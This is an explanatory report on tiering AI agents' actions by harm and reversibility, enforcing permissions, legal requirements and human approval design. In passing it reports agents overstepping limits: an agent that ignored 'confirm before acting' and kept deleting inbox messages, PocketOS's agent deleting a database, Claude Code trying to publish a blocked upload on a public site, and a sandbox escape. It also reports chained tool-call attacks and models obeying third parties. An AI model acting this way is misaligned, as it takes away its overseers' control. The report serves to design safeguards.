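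| Tier 3, 10% | High severity, limited reversibility | Releases of software to live systems, security changes, changes to permissions | Nothing. Dayos will reconsider specific actions as safeguards improve and prove themselves in real use. |

The third question is useful even though it concerns review rather than stakes, because Tier 2 only works if an engineer has the time and information to check the fix. An action belongs in Tier 3 when it is too serious for the agent to take alone and too fast or frequent for anyone to review.

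Dayos is reporting on itself here, and its press release about the case study also advertises Hero at prices starting from $60,000 a year (Dayos, 2026). The company states that the change took 45 days and saved $121,000 a year in licence costs, but it doesn't state how many resets went wrong or how many proposed fixes the engineers rejected. The case therefore shows how a company can set up tiers, but not that the tiers prevented any harm.

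The split is also based on the number of tickets, not potential losses, so the 10% in Tier 3 could account for most of the risk. In Tier 1, the employee who made the request also confirms the solution. They can say whether it solved their problem, but they are no check on whether they should have the access they asked for.

### Eight actions of the refund agent

The shop's scores and grid give these results, again with illustrative amounts:

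| Action | Harm score | Recovery score | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the order that a customer asks about | 1 | 1: there is nothing to undo | 1 |
| Send a standard delivery update to the address on file | 1 | 3: nobody can unsend it | 1, with fixed wording |
| Refund £20 or less to the card that paid | 1 | 2: the customer would have to pay it back | 1, with a cap on the total |
| Refund £20 or less to a different account | 2: an impostor could take another customer's refund | 3: the money may be gone before that customer complains | 2 |
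| Refund more than £20 and up to £1,000 to the card that paid | 2: the amount | 2: the customer would have to pay it back | 2 |
| Refuse a refund | 2: it may deny a legal right | 3: the shop may never hear about its mistake | 2 |
| Tell a customer that a cracked kettle is safe to use | 3: someone could get hurt | 3: nobody can undo an injury | 3 |
| Raise its own refund limit | 3: it could then refund any amount | 2: staff can reset the limit but would have to recover the refunds | 3, whatever the grid gives |

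A £15 refund is in Tier 1 or Tier 2, depending on where the money goes. The delivery update and the safety advice use the same messaging tool but are two tiers apart. A refusal to refund is easy to misclassify because the shop keeps its money and nothing seems to have happened.

The last row is an exception to the grid. The grid would allow the agent to raise its limit with approval, but an agent that can change its own limits can undo the rest of the classification, so the shop should leave changing limits to staff.

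Splitting an action can move part of it to a lower tier. If the agent only drafts a refusal, and an employee must read it before sending it, the drafting is in Tier 1 because staff can discard a bad draft.

### Testing and reviewing the tiers

Two people should score the list separately and compare their results. If they disagree about an entry, it is often because they had different contexts in mind, in which case the entry should be split. They can then test the scheme on the past year's worst complaints. If the most harmful mistakes would have been in Tier 1, the scores are wrong.

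The software needs testing as well. IMDA advises companies to attempt forbidden actions before launch to see whether the software blocks them. Hsu and colleagues compare what a company's documents claim with what the running system allows. If a policy gives an agent read-only access but the agent's credentials also let it write, the company should score it on the credentials. Staff should practice reversing each action and time how long it takes, since a backup that takes four days to restore doesn't justify a recovery score of 1.

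Hsu and colleagues also list changes that should void an assessment, including a new use for the agent, a more consequential class of action, wider access, the loss of an important control, and a new model that could behave differently from the one the company tested. They suggest as an alternative that an assessment could lapse after a set number of days unless someone renews it. A company would do well to use both methods, because an expiry date works even if nobody notices a change.

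### Small actions that add up

An agent that issues 2,000 wrong refunds of £15 costs the shop £30,000, even though each refund falls within Tier 1. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) describes how harm can develop over many uses without any single event making it obvious. Someone therefore has to look for patterns over time, such as a cluster of refunds just under £20 or one customer who reports a fourth broken mug in a month.

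The remedy is a cumulative cap. The shop could let the agent refund up to £40 per customer per month and £1,000 a day overall, and require approval for anything more. The payment software should track total refunds across every copy of the agent, since otherwise two copies could each spend the full allowance.

A badly designed cap can do harm. When Zhang and colleagues capped the total risk of each simulated task, the share of tasks with a seriously harmful error rose from 7.02% to 11.82% with the same amount of computing. Once a task had reached its cap, the system used checks on later actions that carried little risk. The cap covered every kind of action within a 20-step task, so the result isn't evidence against capping refund totals, but it does suggest that the shop should cap refunds specifically and exclude order lookups.

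### Harmless steps that combine

Suppose the shop lets its agent change the email address on a customer's account, since staff can easily change it back. The agent can also send delivery updates to the email address on file. A stranger who persuades the agent to do both learns where the customer lives.

*SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) presents 600 computer tasks built around this problem. In one, a colleague asks the agent to book a spa session for Mei Lin. One page lists the hot tub at 40°C, and another records that she is 22 weeks pregnant and should avoid water above 38°C. The request and each page are harmless on their own, and the booking looks like an ordinary low-stakes action.

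General-purpose models from DeepSeek, Qwen and other developers completed the harmful action in 17.5% to 91.6% of runs, depending on the model and its settings. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI did so in at most 3.6%, though in three of five set-ups they also left many safe versions of the tasks unfinished. The agents had nearly always opened the page that contained the decisive fact. Human annotators did no better when they saw single pages from the harmful tasks, flagging only 2 of 144.

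Attackers can exploit the same gap. *Mind the GAP* (2026) cites an experiment in which attacks that chained individually harmless tool calls succeeded more than 90% of the time.

A company should look in its action records for cases where the agent reads personal details or text from a stranger and then sends something out. It can score common sequences as if they were single actions and put the final step in a higher tier when the earlier steps justify it. IMDA recommends taint tracing, which helps find these sequences by mapping how untrusted data could move through a system. If several agents work together, the company also has to score what they can do as a group. In an example from Hsu and colleagues, one agent retrieves data, another prepares a transaction and a third submits it, though none of them could do all three steps alone.

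### Harm that outlasts the action

Arun notes that reversing an action doesn't necessarily repair the harm it caused. PocketOS got its data back, but too late for customers who had already come to collect their cars. The first tier at Dayos may have the same problem. It includes access requests, presumably because staff can withdraw access. But if an employee has already read a confidential salary file, withdrawing access won't make them forget it, and an audit every two weeks may come too late.

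One sign of this problem is that complaints and compensation claims keep arriving after the company's records show an error as fixed. Scorers can avoid it by asking what harm will have happened by the time someone is likely to notice, rather than what harm will remain after the action is undone. The company can also delay the effect, for example by holding refunds and messages for an hour so that staff can cancel a mistake completely.

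### Rare but extreme losses

A scale that merges likelihood with severity can hide harms that are unlikely but serious. For example, a kettle with a hairline crack will usually boil water without hurting anyone, so an agent that calls it safe will seem to be right nearly every time. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (2025) rates agents' tool calls from 3 (almost certainly no risk) down to 0, and gives a score of 1 to both a likely mild harm and a possible severe one. That may be good enough for comparing agents, but a shop setting an agent's permissions has to distinguish a probable £10 loss from a possible electric shock.

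Scorers who give a low score because the harm has never happened are probably confusing severity with likelihood. They should score severity as if the error had occurred, however rare it is. The company should also remove any permission that the agent doesn't need.

This advice can go too far, since an imaginative person can connect almost any action to a disaster. A reasonable limit is to count an outcome only if someone can describe, step by step, how the agent could cause it with its permissions. IMDA recommends threat modelling, in which security staff write out the sequence of actions an attacker might take, and the same exercise works for accidents.

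### Pressure to label work low-stakes

A team whose work falls in Tier 2 has to wait for approvals, so it has a reason to describe that work as Tier 1. It is unclear how often this happens, but it could do serious harm. When Zhang and colleagues halved every estimate of consequence in their simulation, the share of tasks with a seriously harmful error rose from 7.02% to 18.8%.

Managers should be suspicious if the share of actions in Tier 1 grows without new safeguards to explain it, or if a £38 refund goes out as two refunds of £19. Someone outside the team should approve the team's scores, record the reasons and occasionally re-score a sample. Unscored actions should start in Tier 3, so that the team gains nothing by leaving them off the list.

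It also helps to record how well the evidence supports each score. Hsu and colleagues distinguish between what a company asserts about its agent, what it has tested itself and what an independent assessor has tested. With those labels, a manager can see when a score of "fully reversible" is only the team's opinion.

### Whether a model can do the classifying

Some decisions have to be classified automatically while the agent works, because people can score a few dozen types of action in advance but not every message an agent writes. A computer-use agent doesn't even have a list of tools to start from.

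The agent is a poor choice for classifying its own decisions by their consequences. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) covers tests in which 16 models followed another party's instruction in about 46% of runs when the request was for something reversible, and in about 45% when it was for money or credentials. Zhou and colleagues found that reasoning models often wrote down the conflict between two pages and then confirmed the booking anyway. One DeepSeek model did this in more than 80% of its harmful runs. Toolmakers' labels aren't reliable either, and Younesi advises checking them against the company's own list of permitted tools.

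A separate model can do better if it sees all the relevant facts and is asked a direct question. Zhou and colleagues showed a DeepSeek model the pages of each task and asked whether it was safe to proceed. The model could usually tell the harmful version from the safe one when it saw all the pages, but not when it saw only one of the two decisive pages. Anthropic already uses such an automated check for its coding agent. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) claims the check catches more dangerous commands than manual review, though Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an outside test in which it missed most of the risky actions in ambiguous cases.

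Owiredu-Ashley had three leading models grade 188 records of agents' actions on a seven-level scale, from no harm to a chain of increasingly harmful steps. The models agreed with a rule-based score in 86% to 97% of cases, and when they were wrong they usually exaggerated the harm. But all three missed every chain. The records all came from one test suite, and half were harmless and included for comparison. The models were also grading actions that had already happened, whereas a company has to choose an action's tier before the agent takes it.

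A sensible arrangement is to let fixed rules assign the tier wherever an amount, a recipient or a tool determines it, and to let a model raise that tier but never lower it. The model has to read the customer's messages to detect that a kettle is cracked or a guest is pregnant, so a dishonest customer can try to mislead it. If the customer succeeds, the model fails to raise the tier, but the fixed rules still require approval for a refund to a new account.

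## What law and official guidance already require

A company can choose its own refund limit, but law and official policy determine some other choices. Canadian federal departments must have a person make certain decisions, however accurate their software is. European law gives people rights to human review and to an explanation. A graduated scheme must meet these requirements, though it can be stricter.

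### How Canada scores impact

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* is the fullest official scheme that bases its requirements for both human involvement and explanation on the consequences of a decision. It binds federal departments but not private companies. It covers administrative decisions, meaning official decisions that affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests, such as whether to pay a benefit. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, it also covers systems that only support a decision, even if an officer makes the final one. Systems in a test environment are exempt, so a department can try out an agent there first.

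The department must work out a system's impact level before using it on real cases. It does this with the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. The two largest groups of questions cover the data the system uses (55 points) and the system's impact (52), including how long a decision lasts and whether anyone can reverse it. The rest cover the project (22), the system (17), the algorithm (15) and the type of decision (8). Another 41 questions, worth 77 points, cover how the department manages the risks, for instance through audit trails and ways to challenge a decision.

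The tool deducts 15% from the risk score only if the second set of answers scores at least 80% of the available points (62 or more). The level depends on the resulting score as a percentage of the maximum.

Suppose a system scores 90 points for risk. That is 53% of 169, which is Level III. If the department also earns 62 points for managing the risks, the score falls to 76.5, or 45%, which is Level II. The deduction changes who may make the final decision:

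| Level and score | Typical effects of a decision | Who may decide | Outside review | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I: 0–25% | Little or no impact, reversible and brief | The system, without direct human involvement | None | None |
| II: 26–50% | Moderate impact, likely reversible and short-term | The system, without direct human involvement | At least one expert | None |
| III: 51–75% | High impact, ongoing and hard to reverse | A person, who must also be able to intervene at set points along the way | At least one expert | The department's deputy head |
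| IV: 76–100% | Very high impact, irreversible and perpetual | A person, as at Level III | At least two experts | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

These requirements come from the 2023 version of the directive. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* reports that the government amended the directive in June 2025 to increase transparency, make senior officials more accountable and strengthen testing, so a department should check the current text.

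The explanation requirements also become stricter as the impact rises. At Level I, the department publishes a general explanation of common results. At the highest level, it must give the person affected a plain-language explanation with any decision that denies a benefit or service or involves regulatory action. Both explanations must include any relevant ways to challenge the result.

The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a machine-learning system that helps manage the employment insurance workload gives the system 30 points for risk and 29 for managing the risks. These scores place it at Level I, the lowest level, so the department didn't have to get an outside review or notify claimants.

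### Weak points in the Canadian score

Unlike the shop's grid, the tool adds points together. A system could score all 60 points for impact and type of decision and still be at Level II if it scored no more than 24 of the other 109. It could then decide alone, even though its decisions might fit the directive's description of Level IV.

The tool's instructions say that a department that doesn't know the answer to a question should choose the option with the lowest score, so uncertainty also lowers the result. The shop does the opposite and puts unscored actions in Tier 3 until somebody has assessed them.

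The directive makes up for some of this by requiring the department to publish the assessment and update it when the system's functions or scope change. A department that gives an agent more authority will therefore usually have to reassess it. Only a new assessment can change a system's level, so a good record alone can't move it from Level III to Level II.

The questionnaire also covers whether people can explain how the algorithm reaches its outputs. This is close to the explanation rule, since a system may be placed at a higher level if they can't. But all the questions about the algorithm together are worth only 15 points, so this answer will rarely determine the level.

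### Decisions without a person under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, binds private companies as well as public bodies. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Examples in the regulation's preamble include recruitment without any human involvement and the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

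An organisation may automate such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

Suppose the shop recruits staff in the EU and uses a second agent to screen applicants. The agent reads each CV, ranks the candidates and emails a rejection to the bottom half. If nobody at the shop looks at the ranking, the rejections are solely automated.

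Having a manager click "approve" before the shop's emails go out may not be enough. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London's local councils, cites guidance from European data protection authorities that a decision still counts as solely automated unless a human is meaningfully involved. A manager who approves 200 rejections in a minute therefore doesn't protect the applicants, and probably doesn't protect the shop from a claim either. To make a difference, the manager needs enough information to disagree with the agent and the authority to change the result.

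Article 22 contains no exception for accuracy, so an agent that wrongly rejects one applicant in a thousand is under the same restriction as one that wrongly rejects one in ten. Evidence about an agent's performance can still help the shop decide whether to use one of the article's existing exceptions.

The GDPR also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in these decisions. In 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held in a case involving the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria that this includes the procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data. A plausible reason for a ranking doesn't meet that standard if the agent based the ranking on something else. The European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 in late 2025, so a company should check the current wording before relying on it.

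### High-risk systems under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act classifies systems mainly by their intended use. It has two groups of high-risk systems. Annex I covers AI in products that already have to meet safety laws, such as medical devices. Annex III covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The shop's refund agent probably belongs to neither group, but its recruitment agent falls under employment.

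Some systems in these areas are exempt from the high-risk label. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Compliance Checker* (2025), a guide from a non-profit that works on AI risk, lists several exemptions, including systems that perform a narrow procedural task or improve work a person has already completed. Software that only copies dates from CVs into a spreadsheet might qualify. An agent that ranks applicants would still be high-risk, because the Act applies that label to any system in these areas that profiles people.

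Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop a high-risk system or put their name on it, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking
- interpret its output correctly
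- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar

Article 14 requires oversight to match the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use, which leaves room for a graduated scheme. It does not generally require a person to approve each output. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, where at least two qualified people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

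For an irreversible action, such as sending an applicant a rejection, the most dependable way to provide this kind of oversight is an approval point, where the agent must wait for a person's approval before continuing. A stop button can't undo the rejection once the applicant has read it.

Under Article 26, the organisation using the system (the "deployer" in the Act) must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The shop can't choose someone just because they are free.

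Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer makes a decision about them based on the output of a system listed in Annex III, other than one for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person believes harm their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must clearly explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 can apply even when a human made the final decision.

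If the shop buys a general-purpose agent and uses it to screen applicants, it may itself become the provider of a high-risk system and take on more duties than it expects. The original supplier normally has to help with compliance, unless it clearly stated that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one.

### Which dates moved

The EU postponed much of this in an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026. The full text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparations in member states. The regulation delays Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which contain Articles 14 and 26, but doesn't reword those articles or Article 86. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so its date stayed the same.

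| Provision | Annex III systems, such as recruitment | Annex I systems, such as medical devices |
|---|---|---|
| Article 14, human oversight | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Article 26, duties of deployers | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Article 86, right to an explanation | 2 August 2026, unchanged | Does not apply |

An applicant rejected in October 2026 can already ask for an explanation under Article 86 of the EU AI Act, but the right may have little practical effect before December 2027. It applies only if the system is high-risk, and the EU has delayed the rules that classify systems as high-risk.

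Under the transitional rules in the amended Article 111, the Act generally applies to a high-risk system already in use before the new date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The shop's existing recruitment agent could therefore stay outside the rules for high-risk systems well beyond 2027. Extending the agent's authority might count as a significant change, so the shop should get legal advice first. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

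*AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, criticises the delay because it leaves people without important safeguards for longer. It welcomes the decision to keep fundamental rights impact assessments, which some deployers must carry out before they use a high-risk system. That requirement is also delayed.

Article 4 already requires every company that uses an agent, whatever the risk, to take measures to support AI literacy among the staff who operate it. The 2026 amendment makes clear that the company doesn't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

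### Rules for single decisions and agents that take many steps

Article 22, Article 86 and the Canadian directive all depend on someone being able to identify a decision about a person. That is easy when software approves or rejects a loan application. It is harder with the recruitment agent, which might make dozens of tool requests for each applicant, ending with the rejection email. If the agent misread the CV at the second step, a manager who checks the email will probably miss the mistake.

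EU and Canadian rules partly address this problem, because adding a person at the final step doesn't necessarily take the earlier steps outside the rules. In 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that an automated credit score can itself be the decision under Article 22 if a lender draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, the agent's ranking could be the decision even if a manager writes every rejection. Canada's directive has a similar effect because it covers assessments related to a decision as well as the decision itself.

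A long sequence of steps is harder to explain. "You were rejected for lack of experience" may accurately describe the last step but omit that the agent never opened the second page of the CV. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance for organisations that build or use agents, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), describes a payment that goes wrong after separate agents have planned it, retrieved the data and carried it out. Because each agent handled only part of the work and the logs are fragmented, it is difficult to explain the outcome, assign responsibility or demonstrate compliance.

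Running the agent again may not explain what it did the first time, because it can act differently on an identical request. A company that owes people explanations therefore needs to record the agent's steps as they happen. If it stores everything, the logs can become so long and repetitive that nobody can find the step that mattered.

The AI Act classifies each system as a whole, which mostly avoids the question of which step is the decision. This works best for software with one stable purpose. A manager could move an agent that schedules interviews into a high-risk use with a single instruction, such as "pick the best five." The 2026 amendment mentions "Agentic AI" in a list of codes for the bodies that assess high-risk systems, but it doesn't create separate duties for agents.

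These rules also don't cover many of the accidents the stakes rule is meant to prevent. The deletion of PocketOS's database was not a decision about any individual, so a right to human review or to an explanation would not have prevented it. Contracts and data security law may still make a company liable for such an accident, but they don't specify which actions need approval.

### What governments advise about agents

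The guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate comes closer to filling that gap because it covers what an agent can do to a computer system. Six cyber-security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom wrote it. They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. They also suggest asking whether a repetitive task needs an agent, since dropping a low-value process may be safer than automating it.

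The agencies recommend "graduated autonomy" by name. An organisation should introduce an agent in phases, gradually increasing its access and independence, and use continuous evaluation to decide when to expand or reduce them. It should classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and require a person's approval before any high-impact action. The system's designers or operators must decide when approval is necessary, and the agent must not be able to change its own privileges.

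The agencies' advice isn't entirely consistent. They tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks, but they also describe procedures for high-stakes actions. The limit may be temporary, since they conclude that organisations should begin with low-risk tasks and put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency until security practices and standards mature. On a stricter reading, organisations need the procedures because an agent approved for low-risk work may still come across a high-impact action, as PocketOS's did.

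Under either reading, a company still doesn't know how much evidence it needs before extending an agent's authority. The agencies want people to keep understanding the agent as it becomes more independent, and they recommend logging its reasoning and checking whether its stated intentions match its behaviour. But they don't set a minimum standard of explanation or an acceptable error rate. The guidance is general security advice, so it is also little help with harms such as an unfair rejection.

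IMDA's framework in Singapore is also voluntary, so ignoring its advice on approvals breaks no rule. But organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, whether or not they follow the advice, so a company can't avoid responsibility for a bad refund by blaming the agent.

In May 2026, China's internet regulator, main economic planning agency and industry ministry jointly issued guidelines on AI agents, according to Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026). Their stated aims are to standardise how organisations use agents and to encourage the development of agents. In a translation edited by the newsletter Sinocism, the guidelines define agents broadly, as systems that can perceive, remember, decide, interact and act autonomously, which would include the shop's refund agent.

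### The instruments compared

The binding laws require explanations for the people a decision affects, usually after the decision is made. None of them makes a good explanation a general condition for giving an agent more authority, so a company that wants that condition has to add it itself.

| Instrument | Binding force | Basis of classification | Human role | Explanation owed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
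| Canada's directive | Mandatory for federal departments | Score from a questionnaire, in four levels | A person makes the final decision at Levels III and IV | A general published explanation at Level I, rising to an individual one when a decision goes against someone |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Law | Whether a solely automated decision has legal or similarly significant effects | Meaningful involvement, unless an exception applies; even then, usually a right to human intervention | Meaningful information about the logic involved, under related articles |
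| AI Act, Articles 14 and 86 | Law, with Article 14 delayed to 2027 or 2028 | Intended use, or the product that contains the system | People able to understand, override and stop the system | The system's role and the main elements of the decision, on request, for most Annex III uses |
| Guidance from the six cyber-security agencies | Advice | Impact, likelihood and reversibility of each action | Approval before high-impact actions | None by law; the agencies recommend logs of actions and reasoning |
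| IMDA's framework | Voluntary, though existing legal liability remains | Factors that affect impact and likelihood | Approval of critical steps | None by law |

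## Setting permissions and keeping human approval effective

The six cyber-security agencies advise companies to get a person's approval before any high-impact action, but a written policy doesn't enforce that. If the shop's policy requires approval for refunds over £20 but its payment system accepts any amount from the agent, the agent can issue larger refunds without approval. The shop has to enforce each tier's limits in software. It also has to make sure that the people who approve Tier 2 actions actually check them.

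### Turning tiers into limits

IMDA recommends least privilege, which means giving an agent only the tools and data its task requires. For instance, a coding assistant that already has current software documentation may not need to search the whole web. The shop could limit its refund agent like this (the numbers are again illustrative):

| Limit | What the shop sets | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
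| Least privilege | The agent's login can't reach prices, supplier accounts or its own settings | Tier 3 actions, including ones nobody thought to forbid |
| Read against write access | It can read orders but change only their refund status | Damage to order records |
| Spending caps | £20 for an unreviewed refund, £40 per customer a month, £1,000 a day | Large losses from one mistake or many small ones |
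| Rate cap | Ten unreviewed refunds an hour | A fault that spreads faster than staff can notice it |
| Isolated environment | Any code the agent writes runs on a separate machine with no network access or customer data | Damage to live systems |
| Separate identity | The agent has its own login | Confusion about who made a refund |
| Refusal by default | A refund stays on hold until an approver answers | Refunds that go through because the approver was at lunch |

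The rate cap limits the loss from an undetected fault. If staff look at the totals every two hours, a faulty agent can issue at most 20 unreviewed refunds between checks, which is £400.

Read access needs limits as well, because an agent can leak whatever it reads. IMDA describes how Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, keeps salaries and bank details in a protected area of its hardware and gives its payroll agent only reference codes, so the agent has no personal data to leak. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a credential that sets which employee records the agent may use and the maximum total it may transfer. The hardware blocks and logs anything beyond those limits.

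Agents should have their own identities because an agent that borrows an employee's login can do everything that employee can do. IMDA advises companies to give each agent a unique identity, tie it to a responsible person, department or supervising agent, and keep a central list of identities so that someone can remove old ones. An agent's authority should expire, and nobody should be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. IMDA concedes that current identity systems don't handle this well, particularly when one agent works for several people with different permissions or starts other agents.

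IMDA also advises denying an action when the approver is unreachable or when no policy covers it. This is easy to follow for refunds, which can wait, but harder when delay causes harm, as when a thief is emptying a customer's account. For such cases, a company can decide in advance on a reversible action that the agent may take alone, such as freezing the account.

An agent that is denied permission may try to get the same result another way. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide on permissions, notes that agents are built to do this. Anthropic reports that after its coding agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, the agent tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, until an automated check stopped it. The shop should therefore limit the result itself, such as money leaving its account, and apply that limit to every tool that could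 produce it. It should also alert staff to repeated refusals.

### Why an instruction in a prompt is not a limit

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to. PocketOS had also given its agent explicit safety rules before the agent deleted the company's database.

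An instruction is only part of the text the model reads. It makes some requests less likely but doesn't prevent any of them, and a customer can write text that counteracts it. A check in the payment software applies to the request itself, so the software refuses a £900 request that has no approval on file, whatever the conversation contained.

IMDA therefore prefers fixed rules that the system enforces, especially for risky actions. It adds that a company can define a system rule once, whereas instructions tend to vary between users. But fixed rules can't cover every risk. Rules about amounts and recipients can't detect an abusive message to a customer, for example, so a model may have to judge that. The model will sometimes be wrong, as Anthropic acknowledges of any probabilistic defence. IMDA so advises adding monitoring or human review where a limit is less reliable.

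Firm limits can also reduce the number of approvals. Claude Code originally asked its user before every file change, shell command (an instruction typed to the operating system) and network request. According to InfoQ (2026), Anthropic then added a sandbox, an isolated environment in which the agent can change files in the project folder but has no network access by default. Anthropic reports that permission prompts fell by 84%. But Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* notes that someone must configure the sandbox for each new capability. A sandbox can also fail to contain an agent, as happened with OpenAI's test environments before the breach at Hugging Face.

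### How MSD and Tencent set permissions

IMDA's framework describes two companies that match controls to risk in different ways. MSD, a pharmaceutical company, sorts whole agents into five levels of agency according to factors such as what they may do, which data they use and how closely people oversee them. Agents at the lower levels get a quick, light review. Those in the middle go through MSD's established AI impact assessment, and those at the higher levels go to the company's systems architects, with testing where appropriate.

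MSD considers monitoring insufficient for the highest levels of autonomy. It is building software that checks agents' actions against company policy as they happen, and intends to have this in place before allowing those levels. By default, MSD also restricts an agent that comes with another company's product to acting within that product, because the supplier may not have tested what happens when the agent acts across several systems.

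Tencent, the Chinese technology company, sets permissions for individual actions in CodeBuddy, a coding agent that its own engineers use:

| Action | Default rule |
|---|---|
| Read files or list folders | No approval |
| Edit files | Approval that lasts until the session ends |
| Run a shell command | Approval that can be permanent for a project or command |
| Fetch something from the network | Approval |
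| Use an outside tool | Rules that allow, ask or deny, plus a trust check when a new tool server first connects |

Users and organisations can relax these defaults for a prototype and tighten them for a project with access to live systems. CodeBuddy also explains complicated commands in plain language, including their side effects.

The permanent approval for shell commands is a weak point because a shell command can do much more damage than an edit to one file. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a command that runs a setup script. The command looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. Anthropic found that by June 2026 about half of Claude Code's command-line users had created a standing rule for shell commands, and many of the rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. CodeBuddy partly compensates by asking again when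 a command looks suspicious, even if it resembles one the user has already approved, but this helps only when the software recognises the danger.

Neither company reports how many harmful actions its controls have stopped. MSD's approach is easier to run across a large organisation, but it can't distinguish a £15 refund from a £900 one by the same agent. The shop would do best to use both approaches, reviewing each agent before launch and setting permissions for each action afterwards.

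### What the approver needs to see

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examines 290 reports of agents damaging files. User review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had switched on automatic approval, often to escape hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt didn't give them enough information to judge the action. (Some reports fall into both groups.)

IMDA recommends short approval requests that make the risk clear, instead of long logs. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests also showing whether the user could recover from the action. For a refund, the request might be "£240 to a new bank account, can't be recovered once paid."

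Even a clear description of an action may omit information the approver needs to judge it, as *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out. For example, a £38 refund for a broken mug looks fine until the approver learns that it is the customer's fourth refund this month. The same paper cites work showing that the action someone approves can differ from the one that runs. Payment software should therefore tie each approval to an exact amount and recipient, and request approval again if either changes.

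How a person can respond to an approval request also matters. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes two options in Amazon's Bedrock Agents. The person can confirm the proposed action, or the agent can hand back control so that the person can change the details or add information first. For the riskiest actions, IMDA suggests requiring the person to give a written reason before approving or rejecting.

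People may also pay more attention to plans than to single steps. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those users presumably just wanted a different plan, so the higher rejection rate doesn't prove that they catch more errors. But it is some reason to ask for approval once, while someone can still change the approach.

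### Reducing the number of requests

Letting users set rules in advance can reduce approval requests. Yan tested this on 113 people without software backgrounds, each of whom supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved every action individually, and a second relied on a model to review actions. The third wrote a rule (allow, ask or never) for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

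The third group did worst, with about 60% of the unrequested actions going through, compared with about 40% for people who approved each action and 46% with the model. Its members had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions, and they then approved most of the unrequested actions when asked. A person had approved 133 of the 148 that went through.

The three designs differed in several ways, so the experiment can't isolate why the rules did badly. It does show that people might not use a rule to settle a question even when they can. The shop should set the rules for the refund agent itself rather than leave them to each employee, and it should use the word "never" for prohibitions that have no exceptions.

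Software companies increasingly use a second model to decide which actions need attention. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, by Gomes and McPeak, describes how the coding tool Cursor does this. Its reviewing model is more lenient when the stakes are low, and it can open a script to see what a command would run. When it blocks an action, it sends the agent an explanation, and the agent can often find a safer method without interrupting the user. It blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and about 7% of conversations involve at least one interruption. These figures come from the vendor and measure how often the system intervenes, not how many dangerous actions it allows.

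### How people supervise agents in practice

The best data on how supervision changes with experience are in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the full version of the study that found Claude Code working for longer stretches. It uses two sources. The first is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the API that thousands of customers use to connect their own software to Anthropic's models. The sample covers many kinds of agent, but Anthropic could analyse only single calls with their context, not whole sessions. The second is Claude Code, where Anthropic could follow whole sessions, though nearly all of them involve programming.

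To protect customers' privacy, Anthropic had its model Claude do the classifying. Claude estimated whether a person was involved in each call, whether the action was reversible and how complex the task was. It also scored risk and autonomy from 1 to 10. The main results on supervision were:

| Measure | Starting point | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the user lets Claude Code run without any manual approval | About 20%, for users with fewer than 50 sessions | Over 40%, by 750 sessions |
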